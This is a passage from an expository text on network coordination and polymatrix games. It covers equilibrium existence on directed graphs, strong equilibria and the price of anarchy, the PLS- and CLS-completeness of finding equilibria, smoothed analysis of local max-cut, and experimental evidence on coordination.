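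A decomposition from Cai and Daskalakis shows what can go wrong on other links. They split any link's game into a part that pays both players the average of their two payoffs and a zero-sum part that transfers the rest from one to the other. For example, suppose a link pays the first player 2 for matching and the second player nothing. This is the same as paying both players 1 for matching and then having the second pay 1 to the first. The shared part is a coordination game, but the zero-sum part gives the first player a reason to match and the second a reason to differ, as in matching pennies.

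Apt, Simon and Wojtczak (2016), in *Coordination Games on Directed Graphs*, study networks of such one-way links, where a player may want to match someone who doesn't care about matching them. Suppose three players form a ring, and each gets 1 for choosing the same colour as the player before them. Player 1 starts with red, and players 2 and 3 start with blue. Player 2 switches to red to match player 1, and then player 1 switches to blue to match player 3. Now only player 2 has red. Player 3 then switches to red and player 2 to blue, which leaves only player 3 with red. These steps can continue forever, so the game has no potential of any of the four kinds, even though all three choosing the same colour is an equilibrium.

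Other one-way networks have no pure equilibrium at all. The next example adapts one from Simon and Apt.

| Player | Can choose | Gets 1 for choosing | Gets 2 for matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | red or blue | red | player 3 on blue |
| **2** | red or green | green | player 1 on red |
| **3** | blue or green | blue | player 2 on green |

Each player shares only one colour with the player they want to match. They choose it if that player does, and otherwise choose the colour that gives them a payoff of 1. If player 1 chooses red, player 2 chooses red and player 3 chooses blue, so player 1 wants to switch to blue. If player 1 chooses blue, players 2 and 3 both choose green, so player 1 wants to switch to red. Player 1 wants to switch in both cases, so there is no pure equilibrium.

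If we make the links two-way, so that both players on a link get 2 when they match, the game has a potential function again. The profile (red, red, blue) is now an equilibrium in which the players get 3, 2 and 1. In the one-way network, player 1 would want to switch to match player 3, but now switching would lose the match with player 2.

A network with one-way links has a pure equilibrium if the links never form a cycle. The players can choose in order, each making their best choice after everyone they want to match has chosen. Later choices don't affect the payoffs of earlier players, so nobody has a reason to change.

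A pure equilibrium also exists if there are only two colours, say red and blue, and every player's payoff from a colour rises or stays the same as more players choose it. First, let players switch from red to blue, one at a time, until nobody gains by doing so. Then let players switch from blue to red until nobody gains by that. Nobody who is now red wants to switch to blue:

- Players who stayed red throughout didn't want blue at the end of the first phase, and blue has become no more attractive since.
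- Players who switched to red in the second phase gained by it, and red has become no less attractive since.

With n players this takes at most 2n moves, even in the ring above, where moves in the wrong order can go on forever.

Apt, Simon and Wojtczak (2019) prove in *Coordination Games on Weighted Directed Graphs* that a game on a single ring, with any number of colours, has a pure equilibrium if at most two players receive a bonus for particular colours, or if at most two links have a weight other than 1. The three-colour example, which has three bonuses and three links of weight 2, shows why these limits matter.

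Simon and Apt proved that deciding whether a polymatrix game has a pure equilibrium is, in general, *NP-complete*. This means we can check a proposed equilibrium quickly, but a quick way to tell whether one exists would also give a quick way to solve every other problem whose solutions are quick to check. In a 2016 paper, Apt and colleagues proved that the problem stays NP-complete even if every payoff from a link is 0 or 1.

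The proof turns a logical formula into a network. The formula is a list of clauses, each of which is true if at least one of three conditions holds, such as "x is true" or "y is false". Each variable becomes a player who chooses true or false, and each clause becomes a triangle like the one above, which has no pure equilibrium on its own. Each player in a triangle corresponds to one of the clause's conditions and has a link from the variable in that condition. If the variable makes the condition true, the player can get a payoff of 4 by matching it. That player then stops responding to the other two, which breaks the loop and gives the triangle a pure equilibrium. So the network has a pure equilibrium exactly when some choice of true and false satisfies every clause.

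### When groups can change together

If every player receives the total payoff, the game is a common-payoff game, so no group can improve on an optimum. If each player receives only the payoffs from their own links, a group may be able to gain at the expense of players outside it.

In the three-colour triangle with two-way links, players 1, 2 and 3 get 3, 2 and 1 at (red, red, blue). If players 2 and 3 both switch to green, they each gain 1, while player 1's payoff drops from 3 to 1. Players 3 and 1 can then each gain 1 by switching to blue, after which players 1 and 2 can each gain 1 by switching to red, which returns the game to (red, red, blue). These three profiles are the game's only pure equilibria, and all of them have the highest possible welfare, 6, but in each one some pair can gain by switching together.

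A *k-equilibrium* is a profile in which no group of up to k players can all gain by changing their strategies together. A 1-equilibrium is an ordinary equilibrium, and a *strong equilibrium* is a k-equilibrium for every k. The triangle has pure equilibria but no pure 2-equilibrium.

The potential doesn't prevent this because the change in payoff from the link between the two moving players is included in both players' gains but only once in the potential. So when a pair moves, the potential changes by the sum of their gains minus the change in the payoff from their shared link. In the triangle, this is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, and the pairs can cycle forever.

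If every link pays 1 for matching and there are no private payoffs, the same calculation shows that the potential rises by at least 1 whenever both members of a pair gain, because each gains at least 1 and their shared link rises by at most 1. Pair moves must therefore end, so a 2-equilibrium exists. The argument doesn't extend to groups of three, because their gains may total only 3 while their three shared links also rise by 3, leaving the potential unchanged. *Coordination Games on Graphs* (Apt, de Keijzer and colleagues, 2015) proves that 2-equilibria always exist in these networks and gives an example with no 3-equilibrium.

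Rahn and Schäfer study networks with any non-negative payoffs in which people join a group move only if it multiplies their payoff by more than some factor α. If α is at least 2, group moves must end, whatever the size of the groups. Let G be the group's total payoff before the move, and let C be the part that comes from links with outsiders. The outsiders also receive C from those links, so they can lose at most C, which is no more than G. If every member more than doubles their payoff, the group gains more than G. Every such move therefore raises welfare, and since there are only finitely many profiles, the moves can't continue forever.

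For any α below 2, Rahn and Schäfer construct a game in which group moves can cycle. Such a game might still have a stable profile, since other sequences of moves might end. They construct a game with no stable profile only for α below the golden ratio, about 1.62, using a network like our two-way triangle. In our version, when players 2 and 3 switch to green, player 2's payoff rises by a factor of 1.5 and player 3's by a factor of 2. Rahn and Schäfer set the links at 1.62 times the bonuses, which makes both factors 1.62. They also replace each bonus with a link to an extra player who has only one colour, so the result doesn't depend on private payoffs. These results don't settle whether a stable profile always exists for factors between 1.62 and 2.

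Whether a strong equilibrium exists also depends on the shape of the network. Suppose each link gives a payoff only when both its players choose the same colour, though some links may give more than others. If the network is a tree, meaning it has no loops, a strong equilibrium always exists. Rahn and Schäfer find one by choosing any player as the root and imagining that the players move in turn, from the root outwards, each anticipating the replies of those who come later. The choices they would make in that game form a strong equilibrium of the original one. The result can fail with even one loop, as the triangle shows. For networks with loops, deciding whether a k-equilibrium exists is NP-complete for every fixed k of 2 or more.

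### How far welfare can fall

Stability against groups matters partly because ordinary equilibria in these networks can be very bad. In an example that Rahn and Schäfer take from Apt and colleagues' 2015 paper, each player chooses either a common colour or a private one that nobody else has, and each link gives both its players 1 if their colours match. If everyone chooses their private colour, all payoffs are 0, but nobody can gain by switching alone, so this is an equilibrium. If everyone chose the common colour, each player would get 1 from every neighbour. The *price of anarchy*, which is the ratio of the best welfare to the welfare at the worst equilibrium, is therefore infinite. Dividing each link's payoff differently between its two players wouldn't help, because a player who switches alone still matches no neighbour and so there is no payoff to divide.

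Two neighbours who switched together would each gain 1, so the bad profile isn't a 2-equilibrium. With n players and non-negative payoffs, Rahn and Schäfer prove that the best welfare is at most

2 × (n − 1)/(k − 1)

times the welfare at any k-equilibrium, for k of at least 2. With 11 players, the bound is 20 if pairs can move together, 10 for groups of up to three, 4 for groups of up to six, and 2 if all eleven can. Rahn and Schäfer's examples come within 1 of the bound for every k, and they show that the 2 for strong equilibria is exact. If people move only when their payoff rises by more than a factor of α, the upper bound is α times as large.

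The proof is easiest to follow for strong equilibria without private payoffs. If all the players at a strong equilibrium moved to an optimum, at least one wouldn't gain, so that player already gets at least as much as they would at the optimum. We set that player aside. If only the others moved to their parts of the optimum, again at least one wouldn't gain, so that player already gets at least as much as they would receive at the optimum from the players who remain. We repeat this until nobody is left. This counts each link's payoff at the optimum exactly once, when we set aside the first of its two players. The players' current payoffs therefore add up to at least the sum of the links' payoffs at the optimum, which is half the best welfare. For smaller k, Rahn and Schäfer apply the argument to every group of k players and average the results.

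A line of four players shows that a strong equilibrium can have only half the best possible total payoff. The first player can choose only red, the second red or blue, the third blue or green, and the fourth only green. Two linked players each get 1 if their colors match. If the middle two both choose blue, each gets 1 and the outer two get nothing, for a total of 2. If the second player chose red and the third green, all four would get 1, for a total of 4. But neither middle player can get more than 1, so they have no reason to change, and the outer players have only one color to choose.

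Another way to avoid the worst equilibria is to fix some players' choices. Rahn and Schäfer suppose that a coordinator has a good profile s in mind and can make k of the n players follow it, while the rest maximize their own payoffs. They prove that if the coordinator picks the k players who get the most at s, any equilibrium among the rest has at least k/n of the welfare of s. Each of the other players could follow s and get at least their payoff at s from links with the fixed players, so they get at least that much in equilibrium. Total welfare is therefore at least what the fixed players would get at s, which is at least k/n of the welfare of s because they are the k players who get the most.

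Rahn and Schäfer add that the coordinator can later release the k players, because welfare can only rise as they and the others improve their own payoffs. This holds without private payoffs, since every improvement step then raises welfare by twice the mover's gain, but it can fail when players also have private payoffs. In the earlier two-player example, holding player 1 at A leads player 2 to choose A, which gives the maximum welfare of 4. Once released, player 1 switches to B, and welfare falls to 3.

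## How hard it is to find an equilibrium or the optimum

Every network coordination game has a pure equilibrium, but the proof doesn't provide a quick way to find one. This hardly matters for a game written out as a payoff table, since anyone can search the table for the cell with the largest common payoff. Fabrikant, Papadimitriou and Talwar (2004), in *The Complexity of Pure Nash Equilibria*, point out that the difficulty of finding an equilibrium becomes a meaningful question only when there are many players and the payoffs are given in a more compact form than a table.

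Suppose 100 players each have two actions and four neighbours. The game then has 200 links with four numbers each, so 800 numbers describe it completely, while its payoff table would have 2¹⁰⁰ cells, or about 10³⁰. We can quickly check whether a given profile is an equilibrium by comparing each player's two actions, but finding an equilibrium may take much longer. Computer scientists usually count a problem as tractable if some algorithm solves it in *polynomial time*, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the problem's description. Here the description is the 800 numbers, written out in digits, rather than the payoff table.

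### Local search and cuts

In 1988 Johnson, Papadimitriou and Yannakakis defined a class of problems called *PLS*, for polynomial local search. In a PLS problem, every candidate solution has a value and a set of neighbours. A polynomial-time algorithm can compute the value of any candidate, and can either find a better neighbour or establish that there is none. The task is to find a candidate with no better neighbour. At least one always exists, since the best candidate qualifies.

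Finding a pure equilibrium of a network coordination game is a PLS (polynomial local search) problem. The candidate solutions are the pure profiles, the value of each profile is its potential U (the sum of the links' payoffs), and two profiles are neighbours if they differ in one player's strategy.

A PLS problem is *PLS-complete* if we can translate every other PLS problem into it in polynomial time, and translate the solutions back. A polynomial-time algorithm for one PLS-complete problem would therefore give us one for every PLS problem, but nobody has found such an algorithm. Cai and Daskalakis proved in 2011 that finding a pure equilibrium of a network coordination game is PLS-complete.

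Their proof uses a problem about cutting a graph whose links have weights. A *cut* divides the graph's points into two sides, and its weight is the total weight of the links between the two sides. A *flip* moves one point to the other side, and a cut is *locally maximal* if no flip increases its weight. Schäffer and Yannakakis showed in 1991 that finding a locally maximal cut is PLS-complete.

A graph becomes a game if each point is a player who chooses side 0 or side 1. Each link adds its weight to the payoffs of both its players if they choose different sides, and adds nothing otherwise. U is then the weight of the cut, and a flip is a unilateral deviation, so the pure equilibria are exactly the locally maximal cuts. A quick method for finding pure equilibria would therefore also find locally maximal cuts quickly.

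For example, suppose four players form a ring. Links 1–2 and 3–4 have weight 2, and links 2–3 and 4–1 have weight 3. If players 1 and 2 choose side 0 while 3 and 4 choose side 1, the cut has weight 6. Each player gets 3 and would get 2 by switching sides, so this is an equilibrium. If the players alternate around the ring, every link crosses and the cut has weight 10. Either cut is a correct answer to the PLS problem.

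The same scheme allows negative weights. Fabrikant and colleagues describe a game in which people choose between two parties and want to be with their friends and away from their enemies. In this game, a friendship is a link with a negative weight.

PLS-completeness differs from NP-hardness, which means being at least as hard as the NP-complete problems. *Some coordination problems are harder than others*, by Deligkas and colleagues, says that Cai and Daskalakis showed that finding any equilibrium is NP-hard, but Cai and Daskalakis's theorem doesn't establish this. A PLS problem can be NP-hard only if NP equals co-NP, which most researchers doubt. If the two were equal, then, for example, every logical formula that can't be satisfied would have a short proof that it can't be.

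The theorem is also about the worst case, and some networks are easy. Poljak showed that if every point has at most three neighbours, the number of flips is at most proportional to n², where n is the number of points. Elsässer and Tscheuschner proved in *Settling the complexity of local max-cut (almost) completely* (2010) that finding a locally maximal cut is PLS-complete when points can have up to five neighbours. It is not known whether the problem is PLS-complete with at most four.

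### Long improvement paths

PLS-completeness suggests that every algorithm is slow on some instances, but this assumes that PLS has no fast general method. For algorithms that repeatedly take improvement steps, the slowness is proven without that assumption. Michel and Scott (2023), in *Superpolynomial smoothed complexity of 3-FLIP in Local Max-Cut*, construct graphs on which flipping takes exponentially many steps, whichever improving flip is chosen at each step.

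Fabrikant and colleagues found the same in congestion games, where some profiles are exponentially many improvement steps away from every equilibrium. They also proved that finding an equilibrium that players can reach from a given profile is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, and it includes all of NP and PLS. Predicting where players could end up from a given profile may therefore be much harder than finding some equilibrium.

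On the other hand, a game can have very long improvement paths and still be easy to solve by other means. *Exponential Local Search in Bounded-Occurrence MAX-CSP* (Heimann, Hoang and Hougardy, 2026) studies a problem that we can read as a network coordination game. The players stand in a line, and each has five actions and is linked only to the players next to them. From a certain starting profile, exactly one improvement step is available at every point until the end, and each step raises U by exactly 1. With 2n + 1 players, the process takes 2ⁿ⁺³ − 7 steps, which is 9 for three players, 25 for five and 57 for seven, so the number of steps more than doubles with each additional pair of players.

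With 101 players, there are about 9 × 10¹⁵ steps, which would take a computer more than three months at a billion steps per second. But the same computer could find the optimum almost instantly by *dynamic programming*:

1. For each action of the second player, record the highest payoff the first link can give, and which action of the first player achieves it.
2. For each action of the third player, record the highest total for the first two links, using the totals from step 1.
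3. Continue to the end of the line, pick the best of the last player's five totals, and trace the recorded actions back to the start.

Each link requires comparing 25 pairs of actions, for a total of 2,500 pairs.

With two actions each, players in a line always finish after at most a quadratic number of steps. With three actions each, some improvement paths are exponentially long. For both three and four actions, it remains open whether some starting profiles have only exponentially long paths.

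### Approximate equilibria

As we saw earlier, players who ignore gains smaller than some ε take at most as many steps as the range of U divided by ε. Cai and Daskalakis calculate this bound for networks. Let umax be the largest payoff on any link, ignoring its sign, and dmax the largest number of neighbours any player has. Every player's payoff lies between −dmax × umax and dmax × umax, and U is half the sum of the n players' payoffs, so its range is at most n × dmax × umax. The number of steps is therefore at most

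n × dmax × umax / ε.

For 1,000 players with up to ten neighbours each, link payoffs between −1 and 1, and a tolerance of 0.1, that is at most 100,000 steps.

If all payoffs are whole numbers, every improvement raises the payoff by at least 1, so the players reach an exact equilibrium in at most n × dmax × umax steps. This doesn't contradict PLS-completeness, because the bound grows with the size of the payoffs, while the length of the game's description grows only with their number of digits. A payoff of a million has seven digits but could allow a million times as many steps as a payoff of 1. Hard games of this kind must contain very large numbers, or fractions that need many digits. In Heimann and colleagues' game with 101 players, some payoffs have more than 100 digits, though each step gains only 1.

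When every link of a graph has weight 1, a cut can't weigh more than the number of links, so flips find a locally maximal cut quickly. Even then, *Finding One Local Optimum Is Easy* (2025) proves that finding several different ones is NP-hard.

Fabrikant and colleagues warn that a profile whose potential is close to a local optimum may not be an approximate equilibrium. For example, if the potential is 10,000, a profile within 1% of a local optimum could still let a player who receives 10 get 50 by switching strategies.

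### Adding noise to the payoffs

Games with exponentially long improvement paths depend on precisely chosen payoffs, and small random changes to those payoffs might eliminate the long paths. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng developed *smoothed analysis* to explain why the simplex method for linear programming is fast in practice despite its exponential worst cases. An adversary chooses the input numbers, random noise changes each one, and we ask how long the algorithm takes on average. The parameter φ is the highest probability density that any number may have. Noise spread evenly over an interval of width 0.01 has density 100, so a larger φ allows the noise to be smaller.

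A simple argument shows why noise helps when players have few neighbours. The gain from a flip is a sum of link weights, each with a plus or minus sign. If we fix the signs and every weight except one, the gain lies between 0 and some small δ only if the last weight falls in a particular interval of length δ, which has probability at most φδ. A player with d neighbours has 2^d possible patterns of signs, so n such players have at most n × 2^d possible gains. The probability that any of these lies between 0 and δ is at most n × 2^d × φδ. If we choose δ small enough to make this unlikely, every improvement is probably at least δ, and the number of steps is then at most the range of U divided by δ. This bound is polynomial if d grows no faster than the logarithm of n.

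With more neighbours, there are too many patterns for this argument to work. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2019), in *Smoothed complexity of local Max-Cut and binary Max-CSP*, instead consider long sequences of flips and show that the flips in such a sequence are very unlikely to all bring only tiny gains. Their bound for any graph is φ × n^O(√log n), where the O stands for a constant multiple. This grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than an exponential, and it improves on Etscheid and Röglin's earlier bound of φ × n^O(log n). Schwartzman (2023), in *Local Max-Cut on Sparse Graphs*, calls proving a polynomial bound for all graphs a major open problem.

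Polynomial bounds exist for some dense and some sparse graphs. If every point is linked to every other, *Improving the smoothed complexity of FLIP for max cut problems* (2018) gives a bound proportional to φ × n^7.83, down from φ⁵ × n^15.1. For sparse graphs, Schwartzman gives a bound based on the *arboricity*, the smallest number of loop-free networks that together contain all the links. A star has an arboricity of 1, even though its centre is linked to every other point. The bound is polynomial if the arboricity grows slightly more slowly than log n.

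Boodaghians, Kulkarni and Mehta (2018), in *Smoothed Efficient Algorithms and Reductions for Network Coordination Games*, extended the analysis to games with k actions per player. For a fixed k, they obtained a polynomial bound when everyone is linked to everyone else and a slightly faster-growing one for other networks. They also showed how to translate games with two actions into cut problems without losing the effect of the noise. *On the Smoothed Complexity of Combinatorial Local Search* (2022) gives a bound for networks with m links and at most Δ neighbours per player, proportional to

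k^(4Δ + 6) × n × m² × φ.

For two actions and four neighbours, the first factor is 2²², which is more than four million. The bound therefore shows how the running time grows, but it is little help in estimating how long a particular game would take to solve.

Even with noise, the number of steps in some kinds of local search can grow faster than any polynomial. Michel and Scott proved this for the version in which up to three points can switch sides at once whenever doing so increases the weight of the cut.

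### Finding any equilibrium, pure or mixed

Finding a pure equilibrium is PLS-complete, but finding an equilibrium might be easier if we also accept mixed ones. Suppose every player has two actions, and let x_i be the probability that player i chooses action 1. The expected value of U is then a polynomial in these probabilities. It contains products such as x_1 × x_2, because each link involves two players, but no squares, because no player has a link to themselves. Anagnostides, Panageas and Yan (2026), in *The Complexity of Nash Equilibrium in Network Congestion and Coordination Games*, call such a polynomial *bilinear*.

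The derivative ∂U/∂x_i is what player i gains by playing action 1 instead of action 0. A profile is an equilibrium exactly when, for every player i,

- if x_i > 0, then ∂U/∂x_i ≥ 0, so nobody uses action 1 when action 0 is better;
- if x_i < 1, then ∂U/∂x_i ≤ 0, so nobody uses action 0 when action 1 is better.

These are also the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions for maximising U when each x_i must lie between 0 and 1. A point that satisfies them is called a *KKT point*, or first-order stationary point.

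A KKT point need not be a local maximum. In the High/Low game, let x and y be the players' probabilities of choosing High. Their common payoff is U = 10xy + 5(1 − x)(1 − y), and its derivatives with respect to x and y are 15y − 5 and 15x − 5. The KKT points are (1, 1), (0, 0) and (1/3, 1/3). At (1/3, 1/3) both derivatives are zero, but U rises if both players increase their probabilities together.

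Daskalakis and Papadimitriou introduced the class *CLS* (continuous local search) in 2011 for problems of this kind. It is roughly PLS with a smooth function on a continuous domain instead of values at discrete points. A typical CLS problem is to find a KKT point. In 2022 Fearnley, Goldberg, Hollender and Savani proved that CLS consists of exactly the problems in both PLS and PPAD, a class of problems whose solutions exist by fixed-point arguments like Nash's.

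Finding any equilibrium of a network coordination game is in PPAD by Nash's theorem, and in PLS because a pure equilibrium is an acceptable answer. Cai and Daskalakis took this as a possible sign that the problem was tractable, but left the question open. In September 2026, Anagnostides and colleagues proved that the problem is CLS-complete, even when every player has only two actions. A polynomial-time algorithm for it would therefore yield one for every problem in CLS.

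Their proof starts from the problem of finding a KKT point for minimising a quadratic polynomial p on a box. Fearnley and colleagues showed in 2025 that this problem is CLS-complete. The difficulty is that p may contain squared terms, while the potential of a network game can't.

Using two copies, x and y, of each variable z and replacing z² with xy removes the squares, but the resulting game can have equilibria where the copies disagree. For example, z² − z has a single KKT point on the interval from 0 to 1, at z = 1/2. Doubling it and using two copies gives 2xy − x − y. Minimising this is the same as maximising x + y − 2xy, which is the expected payoff of a game in which two players each get 1 if their actions differ. The mixed equilibrium (1/2, 1/2) gives the KKT point, but the game also has the pure equilibria (1, 0) and (0, 1), which don't give a value for z.

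No construction can avoid this by eliminating pure equilibria, because every network coordination game has one. Anagnostides and colleagues therefore make the pure equilibria encode answers too:

1. They place a fine grid on the box and look for a grid point where no single step along the grid lowers p. Such a point is nearly a KKT point of p, and a known rounding method turns it into an exact one.
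2. This search is a PLS problem, so they translate it into a cut problem, with one bit for each point of the graph.
3. For each bit, they add two "control" variables and a full set of paired copies of p's variables. They then combine everything into one bilinear potential.

At every KKT point of this potential, the two controls for each bit are equal. If the controls for some bit lie strictly between 0 and 1, their derivatives must be zero. This cancels a term that could make that bit's copies differ, so the copies agree and give a KKT point of p. If every control is 0 or 1, the controls describe a locally maximal cut, which translates back into a KKT point of p through the grid. In both cases, an equilibrium of the game gives a solution to the original problem.

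Anagnostides and colleagues write the potential as a game by turning each product into a link and adding one extra player for the terms that involve a single variable. Babichenko and Rubinstein had already proved a similar result for congestion games in 2021, but they used payoffs shared among groups of five players, while Anagnostides and colleagues needed only pairs. Anagnostides and colleagues also used their result to show that finding an equilibrium is CLS-complete in traffic networks where the delay on each road is proportional to the number of users.

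CLS-completeness is weaker evidence of difficulty than PLS-completeness. Every CLS problem is also in PLS, so a fast method for PLS would solve CLS too, but a fast method for CLS might not solve PLS. Still, Hubáček and Yogev showed in 2020 that some CLS problems are hard if certain cryptographic assumptions hold. The completeness theorem is about exact equilibria, and players with a moderate tolerance can still reach an approximate equilibrium quickly by improvement steps.

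### Finding the optimum

An optimum of a common-payoff game is an equilibrium, so any method that finds the optimum also finds an equilibrium. Sometimes this is the quickest way to find one. Fabrikant and colleagues use this approach for traffic networks in which all n drivers have the same origin and destination. They replace each road with n parallel lanes, each for one driver. The first lane's delay is the road's delay with one driver on it, the second lane's is the road's delay with two, and so on. A standard algorithm finds the way to send n drivers through the network with the smallest total delay over the lanes used, which minimises Rosenthal's potential.

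For the six drivers in the earlier example, the main road's lanes cost 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12, and each lane of the back road costs 11. The six cheapest lanes are the main road's first five and one on the back road, and their total cost, 41, is the minimum of the potential.

More often, the optimum is harder to find than an equilibrium. In the game based on cuts, an optimum is a cut of maximum weight, which is NP-hard to find. The problem is much easier in a network where each player has two actions and every link rewards matching. Everyone choosing the same action is then an equilibrium, and Deligkas, Eiben and colleagues (2023) show in *Complexity of Efficient Outcomes in Binary-Action Polymatrix Games* that we can also find the optimum in polynomial time.

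Their method turns the game into the problem of finding a cut with the *smallest* weight, for which fast algorithms exist. Take a link that pays 10 if both players choose High, 5 if both choose Low and 0 if they differ. We can rewrite its payoff as the sum of 5 for each player who chooses High and 2.5 for each who chooses Low, minus a penalty of 7.5 if they differ:

| Choices | Individual amounts | Penalty | Payoff |
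|---|---|---|---|
| **Both High** | 5 + 5 | 0 | 10 |
| **One of each** | 5 + 2.5 | 7.5 | 0 |
| **Both Low** | 2.5 + 2.5 | 0 | 5 |

In a larger network, we add up each player's individual amounts over all their links. We then add two points, H and L, which must be on opposite sides of the cut. Players on H's side choose High, and players on L's side choose Low. Each player's link to H has a weight equal to their total individual amount for High, so it crosses the cut only if they choose Low and give up that amount. Their link to L works the same way, with their total for Low. The links between players have the penalties as their weights. The weight of a cut is then the total the players give up plus the penalties, so the smallest cut gives the highest U.

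This requires the penalties to be zero or positive. For a link that pays a if both players choose the first action, d if both choose the second, and b or c if they differ, the penalty is (a + d − b − c)/2. The method therefore works if a + d ≥ b + c on every link. The optimum is also easy to find if a is the largest payoff on every link, or if d is, since it is then optimal for everyone to choose the same action. Deligkas and colleagues prove that for any other set of permitted link payoffs, finding the optimum is NP-hard. This includes *anti-coordination* games, where the players on every link do better by choosing different actions.

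A particular network can be easy to solve even if its links reward differing. In the ring of four players, if we swap the names of the actions for players 2 and 4, every link rewards matching. This works whenever we can divide the players into two groups with links only between the groups, which is impossible for a triangle.

If the two players on a link receive different payoffs, the profile with the highest welfare may be unstable, so finding the best equilibrium becomes a separate problem. Deligkas and colleagues consider networks where everyone wants to match but two types of player may prefer different actions, as in our earlier square with payoffs of 9 and 1. We can find the highest welfare in polynomial time, but finding the best equilibrium is NP-hard when the types prefer different actions, unless each type gets nothing from matching on the other's favourite.

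The optimum can be hard to find even when two players share every payoff and each moves only once. Chu and Halpern (2001), in *On the NP-Completeness of Finding an Optimal Strategy in Games*, study games that begin with a chance move, such as the weather in our example of the park and the café. Each player observes something about the result and then acts. Chu and Halpern prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether some pair of rules for choosing actions gives an expected payoff of at least a given number.

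The proof turns a logical formula into a game. As in the earlier proof about one-way networks, each of the formula's n clauses has three conditions, such as "x is true", and at least one must hold. Chance picks one of the 3n conditions, all equally likely. The first player sees only which variable the condition is about, and declares it true or false. The second player sees only which clause the condition came from, and picks one of that clause's three conditions. Both get 3 if the second player picks the same condition as chance and the first player's declaration makes it true. Otherwise, both get 0.

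The second player matches chance's choice one time in three, so the expected payoff can't exceed 1. It reaches 1 only if the first player's rule makes at least one condition in every clause true and the second player's rule always picks a true one. So the players can achieve 1 exactly when the formula can be satisfied.

The problem would be easy if someone had already written out the payoff table, but with 50 variables the first player alone has 2⁵⁰ rules. It would also be easy without the chance move, because the players could look through the possible outcomes and choose the path to the best one.

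An equilibrium of the same game is easy to find. The expected payoff is the number of clauses for which the second player picks a condition that the first player makes true, divided by n. Each improvement step adds at least one such clause, so the players reach an equilibrium in at most n steps. Each step is also easy to compute, since a player can choose the best action separately for each observation. But the equilibrium they reach may satisfy fewer clauses than the optimum, and Chu and Halpern add that even getting within some fixed fraction of the optimum is NP-hard.

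## Equilibria that are not optimal

A stable profile in a common-payoff game need not be optimal, even though every optimum is stable. In the High/Low game, for example, (Low, Low) is stable but not optimal. A team that finds no member can improve the result alone still doesn't know whether two or more members could improve it by changing their choices together.

### How much the players can lose

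Suppose (High, High) gives each player a payoff of H instead of 10. (Low, Low) is still an equilibrium with a payoff of 5, however large H is, so the ratio of the best equilibrium payoff to the worst has no upper bound.

The game also has an equilibrium in which both players randomise, and it is worse than (Low, Low). Each plays High with probability 5/(H + 5), which makes the other indifferent between the two actions, and each gets 5H/(H + 5) on average. The payoff in the best equilibrium is therefore (H + 5)/5 times the payoff in the worst, which is 3 times if H is 10 and 201 times if H is 1,000.

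These ratios depend on where the payoff scale has its zero. Adding 100 to every payoff in the original game changes nobody's incentives and leaves the loss at 5 per player, but (High, High) then gives each player only about 5% more than (Low, Low).

With more players, more of them may have to change at once. Suppose 100 players each get 10 if all choose High, 5 if all choose Low, and 0 otherwise. If 99 switch from Low to High, everyone gets 0 unless the last player also switches.

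Radner's theorem rules out suboptimal equilibria when the payoff is smooth and concave in all the actions jointly, but they can exist if the players must choose whole numbers. *Discrete Concavity for Potential Games* (Ui, 2006) gives an example in which two players choose x and y between 0 and 1, and both get xy − x² − y² + x/3 + y/2. The only equilibrium is the optimum, (7/18, 4/9). If the players can choose only 0 or 1, the optimum is (0, 0), with a payoff of 0. But (1, 1), with a payoff of −1/6, is also an equilibrium, because the payoff falls to −1/2 if only the first player switches to 0 and to −2/3 if only the second does.

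Ui gives a condition that rules out suboptimal equilibria when actions are whole numbers. For any two profiles that are two steps apart, where a step changes one player's number by 1, the best profile one step from both must be better than the worse of the two, or at least as good as both if they are equal. The example fails this condition because the best profile between (0, 0) and (1, 1) is worth −1/2, which is less than either. When the condition holds, we can choose a route from any equilibrium to any other profile along which the payoff never rises, so every equilibrium is optimal. The first step can't raise the payoff because it starts at an equilibrium, and a later rise would leave a dip that the condition forbids.

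### Why "choose High" needs an argument

If each player chooses the best reply to what they expect the other to do, advising both to choose High is circular, even though most people would say they obviously should. Row should choose High if the probability that Column will do so is at least 1/3, and Column's choice depends in the same way on what Row will do. If each expects the other to choose Low, neither makes a mistake by choosing Low.

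Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, calls this doubt about other players' choices *strategic uncertainty*. Most attempts to narrow down the set of equilibria don't address it, because they only test whether a player who already expects an equilibrium has good reason to play their part in it. Every strict equilibrium passes this test. The theory that John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten published in 1988 is an exception. It includes a principle of *payoff dominance*, under which players choose the equilibrium that is better for all of them than any other. This principle selects (High, High), but it doesn't explain why a player should expect the others to follow it.

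### When effort is free and when it is costly

Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil tested what people actually do in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty* (1990). Students at Texas A&M University, in groups of 14 to 16, each chose an effort from 1 to 7 without communicating. After each round they learned the lowest effort in the group, and each received, in dollars,

0.60 + 0.20 × (lowest effort) − b × (own effort).

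In treatment A, b was 0.10, so players who chose different efforts received different amounts. This wasn't a common-payoff game, although the optimum, with everyone choosing 7, was an equilibrium. In treatment B, b was zero, so everyone in the group always received the same amount.

| | All choose 7 | Choosing 7 when the lowest is 1 | Choosing 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Treatment A: costly effort** | $1.30 | $0.10 | $0.70 |
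| **Treatment B: free effort** | $2.00 | $0.80 | $0.80 |

In treatment A, the students' first choices varied widely, but according to Crawford, 72% reached effort 1 within ten rounds. Most groups then played treatment B, where effort was not costly. There, 84% chose 7 in the first round and 96% by the fifth. When effort became costly again, 84% reached effort 1 within five rounds, even though they had just seen almost everyone choose 7.

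Treatment B has many bad equilibria. Whenever two or more players share the lowest effort chosen, no player can raise the minimum alone, so nobody can gain by deviating. With 15 players, this is true of about 73% of the 4.7 trillion profiles. The students avoided most of these equilibria, probably because choosing 7 never paid less than choosing a lower effort, whatever the others did.

High/Low is a harder test, since a player who chooses High loses 5 if the other chooses Low. Treatment B is therefore evidence that players will reach the optimum in common-payoff games where aiming for it is safe, and weaker evidence about games where it is risky. Even 96% may not be enough when one person can hold back the group. If 15 people each independently chose 7 with probability 0.96, all 15 would do so only 54% of the time.

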